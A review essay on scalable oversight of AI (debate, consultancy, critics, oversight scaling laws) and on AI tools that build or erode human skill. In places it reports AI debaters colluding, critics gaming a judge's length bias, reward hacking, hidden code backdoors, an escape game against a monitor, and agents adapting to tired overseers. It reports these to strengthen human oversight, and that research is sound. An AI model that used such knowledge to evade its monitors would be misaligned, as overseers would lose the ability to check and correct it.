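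In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. For example, they might debate whether a new model lies less than the old one. One says that lies fell by 40%. The other replies that the new model faced less pressure, and that the rate of lying under pressure rose from 20% to 30%. The first objects that a result from 100 conversations could be a fluke, and the second points out that the rate also doubled without pressure. The judge only has to settle the points on which they disagree. Debate assumes that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it, which gives the honest side an advantage. It also assumes that the two models don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

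Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. To judge whether a new model lies less than an old one, for example, people can ask how many lies each model told, whether both took the same test, and whether the rate fell in each kind of conversation. They can answer these questions themselves or check an AI's answers. This assumes that somebody thinks of every question that matters and that the answers can be combined to settle the original question. If nobody asks whether the tests were the same, the conclusion can be wrong even when every smaller answer is right.

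In a related method, recursive reward modelling, people train AI evaluators to make parts of the judgement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines debate with decomposition by having models work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simple points that a weaker judge can check. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank methods like these for AI agents in real use, where the work often has no intermediate steps with verifiable answers.

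### How researchers test these methods

To score a judge, researchers have to know the right answer while the judge does not. One approach is "sandwiching", which *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes as using a model that does better than unaided non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts judge the model's work with AI help, and researchers check their judgments against the experts' answers. Another approach is to hide information from the judge, for example by having two debaters argue about a story that only they can read.

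Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In many experiments, the model must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In "open consultancy", the model argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. With such a judge, a method that gives 65% accuracy would beat ordinary consultancy but lose to open consultancy.

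Even a high score can be misleading, because a person who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time scores 90% and catches none of its errors. Experiments should therefore measure three things separately:

- how accurate people are with the aid
- how accurate they are when the AI is wrong or misleading
- how accurate they are after the aid is gone

Only the last of these measures verification capacity, which by definition excludes help from the AI.

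### Early experiments

The first results were encouraging. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds, in its review of this work, that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. An overseer therefore can't assume that better critics will be enough to help her find the flaws in stronger models' work.

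In a sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who simply chatted with a model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Perhaps many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

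This strategy can work well without any skill at judging AI. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest. She scores about 65 alone. If the model gets 70% right, whether or not she knows the answer, then using it for the other 70 questions raises her score to 30 + 49 = 79. She beats the model by 9 points without evaluating its arguments, but this advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question she can.

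Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate about passages that the judge could not read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the mistakes people made with a consultant happened because it obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that judges believed stronger consultants more often, which made them less accurate.

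Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found that debate consistently beat having the judge answer directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Some of debate's early success therefore came from revealing evidence that the experimenters had hidden. Revealing evidence would help a regulator who sees only a published summary more than it would help a release team, which already has the transcripts and has to work out what they mean.

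### Newer experiments with human judges

Recchia and colleagues tested whether simple forms of help work when people know that a model is usually right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had already answered three of the four correctly. Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its original answer every time.

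Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement. But they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the cases that matter most for oversight. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

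The second study tested a form of decomposition. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and half also got a list of smaller questions to look into. For instance, the list for checking a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" included looking up the exact meaning of the word *klaku*. People with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for people without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the smaller questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

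Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people found support for some claim in the answer and took it as support for the conclusion. A bonus of $15 for each right answer did not prevent this. Ten other people who did the research without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that AI made no difference, but the result gives little reason to think the AI helped much.

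*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, for its debates and recruited 507 people across five experiments. Judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development that most people know little about, such as mirror life, then read a debate and chose again. Each side of the debate had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant who was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges became more confident.

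The comparison favours debate, but less strongly than it seems to. The judges who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. The percentages also imply that only about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups this small, chance could easily explain both the 9-point gap between the final scores and the difference between 57.6% and 50%.

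Combining several judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further gain. Confident judgements were also more often right. Of the judgements people made after reading a debate but before discussing it, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. An organisation could act on confident judgements and investigate the rest, but people were that confident in only 28% of judgements. Confidence can also mislead, as it did with the freelancers who grew more confident in GPT-4's mistakes.

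Other recent results are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it with 70.1% accuracy after reading AI debates. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of presenting an AI agent's work. Participants reading the usual list of steps missed small but important errors. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. Saving time helps a reviewer who has too much to read, but the extra confidence could be harmful if it leads her to check less.

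### When a critic helps and when it doesn't

Researchers often use weaker AI models to stand in for human judges, which lets them run far more tests. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model answered a problem and defended its answer, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and the weaker model judged. Neither copy had to argue for an answer it had assessed as wrong, so the comparison with a setup that had no critic was fair.

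The critic helped in three of the five pairs, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and accepted right ones about as often as before. A single critique, which is much cheaper than a full debate, provided nearly all the benefit, and further argument made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also became far less likely to check the answer after reading the critic's opinion, which it treated as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge and the judge checks its claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions make sense for people too. As people lose skill, they can more easily find a critic that is better than they are, but they have more trouble checking its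 claims.

Carro and colleagues also found that debate doesn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a developer can't assume that debate will work as well when weaker AI models replace human judges.

Critics may be more useful during training. When a judge has blind spots, training tends to produce work that exploits them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

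| Training method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is probably the more valuable result because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

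But the method worked only with a word limit. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes kept the critic from explaining its objections properly. People may need similar protection, since AI systems persuaded them mainly by making more claims than human persuaders could.

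### When the AI is much stronger than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chance of success changes as the AI becomes stronger. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent:

- in Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players
- in debate, a judge tries to pick the side that is right
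- in the code game, the overseer looks for a hidden malicious function, or backdoor
- in the escape game, a monitor tries to keep an AI from breaking out of a fictional company

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. A model can be better at some games than its general ability suggests, so each model had a rating for general ability and separate ratings for playing each side of each game. Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability:

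| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Escape | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate at this gap is far higher than the others, but the judge did hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two sides. The estimates generally fall further as the opponent gets stronger, with debate levelling off near 50%.

The trends are more encouraging for debate. Stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the models improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. In the code game, stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers because their backdoors were more likely to work. The backdoors that worked were no better hidden.

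These estimates already allow for intermediate models, each of which oversees a slightly stronger one. This resembles the series of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Intermediate models make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent in some game, because the game is easier for overseers. It has to oversee a model 400 points stronger in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to the rating for either side. The formula then gives:

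| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work better than one, but adding more worsens the result. If the game favoured the opponent, intermediate steps would not help.

Engels and colleagues used only AI models as players, telling them to deceive or to catch deception, and took the ratings of general ability from a public leaderboard based on people's preferences. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often real oversight would fail. They do suggest that a method that works on today's models can fail when the gap in ability widens, and that some kinds of oversight will fail much sooner than others.

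### Accuracy with, despite and without the aid

The experiments differ in which outcomes they measured:

| Experiment | Accuracy with the aid | When the AI's answer is wrong | After the aid is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | 73%, against 69% without them | Better than without them | Not measured |
| Lists of smaller questions (Recchia and colleagues) | 73%, against 74% without them | No better | Not measured |
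| Debate with human judges (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6%, up from 41.3% | One side is always wrong | 58.4% on related questions, against 50.6% |
| Critique with AI judges (Elasky and colleagues) | Better in 3 of 5 pairs | Accepted fewer wrong answers in those pairs | Does not apply |
| Oversight games (Engels and colleagues) | 9.4% to 51.7% at a 400-point gap | The opponent always tries to win | Does not apply |

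The last column doesn't apply to the AI judges. They don't learn from one case to the next, so they perform exactly as before once the critic is removed. The column is an important measure for people, who may learn something from the critic or come to depend on it.

Carro and colleagues came closest to measuring whether this kind of help improves people's own judgment. In one experiment, people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question about the same development without a debate. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The difference was not significant, with a plausible range for the later score of 49% to 67%. The result is also weak evidence about skill, because people answered straight after the debate and may have learned a useful fact from it. For example, reading that supersonic airliners once carried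 passengers would help someone answer other questions about those aircraft without making them a better judge of arguments.

None of these experiments shows whether people who use AI critics for a year become better or worse at finding faults without them. A randomised trial like the one Gan and Gan propose for AI checkers would help answer this.

### When there is no fact to point to

These experiments had to use questions with known answers in order to score the judges. None asked people to judge a safety assessment. *FindTheFlaws* similarly criticizes earlier tests, some of which used grade-school math problems that are arguably unlike the work people will need help overseeing.

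In the honesty example, the critic could settle the matter by pointing to two numbers in a file. A dispute about ten reassuring safety papers that all depend on the same theory seems harder to settle. A critic could help a great deal by pointing out the shared theory, which the team might not have noticed, but the team would then have to judge how likely the theory is to be wrong. One debater might say that the theory has passed every test so far, and the other that all the tests used weaker models. Both claims could be true, and the judge would still have to decide how much each one matters.

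Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and recursive reward modelling may not work for safety assessments because neither method has a good way to combine correlated evidence. Simple decomposition could hide the problem, since a team that asked one question about each paper might never ask what the papers have in common.

Mathematical guarantees for these methods also depend on knowing how often the checks fail. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person checks a model's claims, and the guarantees require limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a check passes 20% of false claims when done properly, and the person does it wrongly 10% of the time, in which case it passes everything. A false claim then gets through 28% of the time (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1). Three independent checks would let through about 2% of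 false claims.

A team could measure these rates for code by planting bugs. But there may be no past cases to measure them on for a question such as whether a theory of today's models will hold for the next model. The checks also may not be independent. If the reviewer misunderstands the theory and therefore does all three wrongly, the false claim will pass every time.

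## AI assistance that builds or preserves human skill

A reviewer who misunderstands the theory behind a safety claim may need a teacher more than a critic, and AI systems can teach. If they taught well enough, people could use AI every day and still get better at judging work without it. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to test people again without the AI.

### One model with two sets of instructions

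Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

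Classes were randomly assigned to practice with only their notes and textbooks, with an open chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a guided tutor. The chatbot and the tutor both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

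Compared with notes and textbooks, the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those students. The tutor's true effect on exam scores could plausibly range from a 9% loss to a 7% gain.

The two tools differed only in their instructions. The tutor's instructions told GPT-4 to ask students what they had tried, give small hints, and never reveal the full solution. They also included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written. The open chatbot lacked this material, and when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time.

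The chatbot could therefore have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by letting them copy its answers. Bastani and colleagues think the harm came mostly from copying. When the chatbot tended to reason badly about a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Students also seem to have copied the chatbot's arithmetic mistakes, even though they knew enough to catch them.

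The students with the chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. An employer who asked staff whether an AI tool was harming their skills might get equally unreliable answers.

### When learners control the help

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani ran a longer trial with chess club members, who practised at home for 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the 216 participants had all trained for at least a year and that about half were 18 or under. Everyone received automatic tips at important moments in their games. One group could also press a button to see the best move.

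According to Knowledge at Wharton, the players with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%. The gap was still there weeks after the training ended. Players used the button sparingly at first but were pressing it every three or four moves by the end, and they told the researchers they knew this would hurt their learning. Strong players overused the button too. Because both groups got automatic tips, the trial can't show whether the tips were better than no AI at all.

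The timing of help may also matter. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform. AI feedback on their failures improved their later play, but feedback on their successes made it worse, and they were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. A tool for reviewers could correct for this by automatically showing its analysis whenever a reviewer misses a fault.

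### People who kept what they learned

Some people are more skilled after using AI. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on improving a badly written cover letter. Some then practised with an AI tool that rewrote the letter for them, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Afterwards, everyone rewrote another letter without AI.

The people who had practised with AI did better than those who had practised alone by 0.38 standard deviations, so the average person in the AI group wrote a better letter than about 65% of the other group. The advantage was just as large a day later, although the AI group had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. In another experiment by the same researchers, people who only saw an AI-written letter improved as much as people who practised with the tool, so the benefit probably came from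 seeing a good example.

GPT-4o graded the letters and may have favoured writing that resembled AI's. Human readers saw a smaller difference. When they picked which of two letter writers they would rather interview, they chose people from the AI group 54% of the time and people who had practised alone 50%.

A good cover letter shows readers most of what they need to do to write one, but a finished program doesn't show how someone found its bugs. This may be why the programmers who let AI write their Trio code learned so little about debugging.

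*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI system that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the system went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. This evidence comes from one company and is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Tsipursky suggests that the agents may have learned because they could revise each suggestion and see how the customer reacted.

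### Learning from a stronger player

In these studies, the AI taught things that many people already knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether experts can learn something new from a system much better than they are. The researchers used AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for ideas behind its plans, and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples.

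Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their individual scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. These percentages imply that together they solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's defences, then retreated it to the same square. The grandmaster understood the point after seeing the calculation. This player had found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four puzzles, but found it in two of four new puzzles with the same underlying idea.

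The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure how closely the players agreed with it. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's results show its judgement is good. But if people learned to agree with an AI system about its own safety, a higher score could mean they had learned its mistakes.

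### Making people think before they see the answer

Software can also require people to think for themselves before they rely on AI. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation have used them for years, for example by making a doctor consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

In an early test with AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

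| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design were right more than three times as often as people using the AI without one, but still far less often than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people using the forcing design must have done slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%). The design is worthwhile if accepting a bad suggestion does more damage than rejecting a good one, as it usually would in a safety review.

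People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its software by user ratings might therefore get a version that lets more errors through.

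The forcing designs may also help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. Among these people, the share who got the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. On the simpler task of choosing what to remove, the two groups benefited about equally.

This study lasted about 15 minutes and did not test whether people judged better after the AI was removed. The chess trial is a reason to doubt one of the designs, a button that reveals the AI's answer. The button did no worse than the other forcing designs in a short experiment, but the chess players pressed theirs more and more over three months.

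Researchers have since tried forcing functions with newer kinds of AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies them to the plans an AI system makes for a writing task. It warns that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse.

### Proposals for agents and workplaces

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, bring together many such measures for people who supervise AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because approving an agent's work all day wears down the attention and skill that the job requires. If developers then train agents on the approvals of tired people, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to change how agents work and employers to change how people work with them:

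| What would change | Examples |
|---|---|
| When people see the AI's view | They record their own decision first, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind |
| What they have to approve | The agent groups related actions together and asks only about those that need human judgement |
| How managers check attention | They plant known errors, and watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same |
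| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping |
| Working hours | Staff take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Incentives | Reviewers have no output targets and do not benefit from approving the work |

This is a position paper, so Mitchell and colleagues did not test the measures. Buçinca and colleagues had already tested recording a decision first. Regular practice without AI has precedents in the rules for pilots and reactor operators, but nobody has shown how much practice an overseer of AI agents would need.

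Mitchell and colleagues describe two ideas as new, and neither has been tested. A manager could track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The manager could also check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer gets tired, which might mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers like this is workplace surveillance. If managers used the data to judge performance, staff could leave files open longer to look careful. Planted errors would be harder to game, because a reviewer has to find them.

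One objection is that people will adapt to agents without such measures, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent acts while people are still trying to follow what it is doing. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The chess trial partly supports their view, because players relied on the button more over time, even though they knew better.

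### Judging systems more capable than their overseers

These results show that a tool's design can affect how much people learn from it, at least for skills with known answers. Some of the skills an overseer needs are of this kind. Safety researchers could collect old studies with faults that experts have already found, such as test questions that leaked into a model's training data. A tutor could then have a newcomer write down what she thinks is wrong with a study, give her hints, and show her the answer only at the end. This might reduce the risk that newcomers never learn to find such faults.

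But the maths tutor worked from solutions that teachers had written, and nobody can write the solution to a question such as whether tests of today's models will predict how the next one behaves. A tutor would have to rely on its own answers, like the open chatbot that was right about half the time, and the learner would have no exam to show her which answers were wrong. If the tutor were the model she was learning to judge, she might also pick up its blind spots.

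Forcing functions are limited in a different way, because they rely on judgement people already have. In the meal experiment, people without AI identified the right ingredient 49% of the time on the questions the AI got wrong. Requiring a reviewer to answer before she sees the AI's answer would achieve little if she could do no better than guess on her own.

The grandmasters are the most hopeful case, because they learned from a system that no human can beat. But they were already among the best players in the world and could follow AlphaZero's calculations move by move. An overseer might learn from a more capable AI in the same way if the AI could break its reasoning into steps she could check.

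### Who would pay for slower tools

A tool that preserves skill may slow its users down. A programmer who received 200 suggestions a day and had to wait 30 seconds for each would lose 100 minutes. Her employer could cut this to 10 minutes by delaying only one suggestion in ten, chosen at random, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to keep her in practice.

The guided tutor required extra work from teachers as well as students. Students spent only 13% more time with it than with the chatbot and did much better during practice, but teachers had to prepare a solution and a list of common mistakes for every problem.

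Users are unlikely to demand such tools because they are bad at judging which ones help them learn. The students with the chatbot did not notice they had learned less. When Lira and colleagues described their experiment to other people, about 65% wrongly predicted that practising alone would work better than practising with AI. People also said they would pay 38 cents for feedback from a professional editor but only 28 cents for the AI tool, although people learned more from the AI tool when the researchers compared the two.

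Employers have more to gain, but the benefits come later and may go to whichever company hires the worker next. A software supplier that added delays could also lose customers to a faster rival.

An AI company could more easily provide slower tools and time to practise if only the people who judge whether AI systems are safe needed them, since there may be only a few hundred such people. The company would be most reluctant to do this just before a release, when their judgement matters most. A regulator could require these reviewers to pass regular tests without AI and let the company choose their tools.
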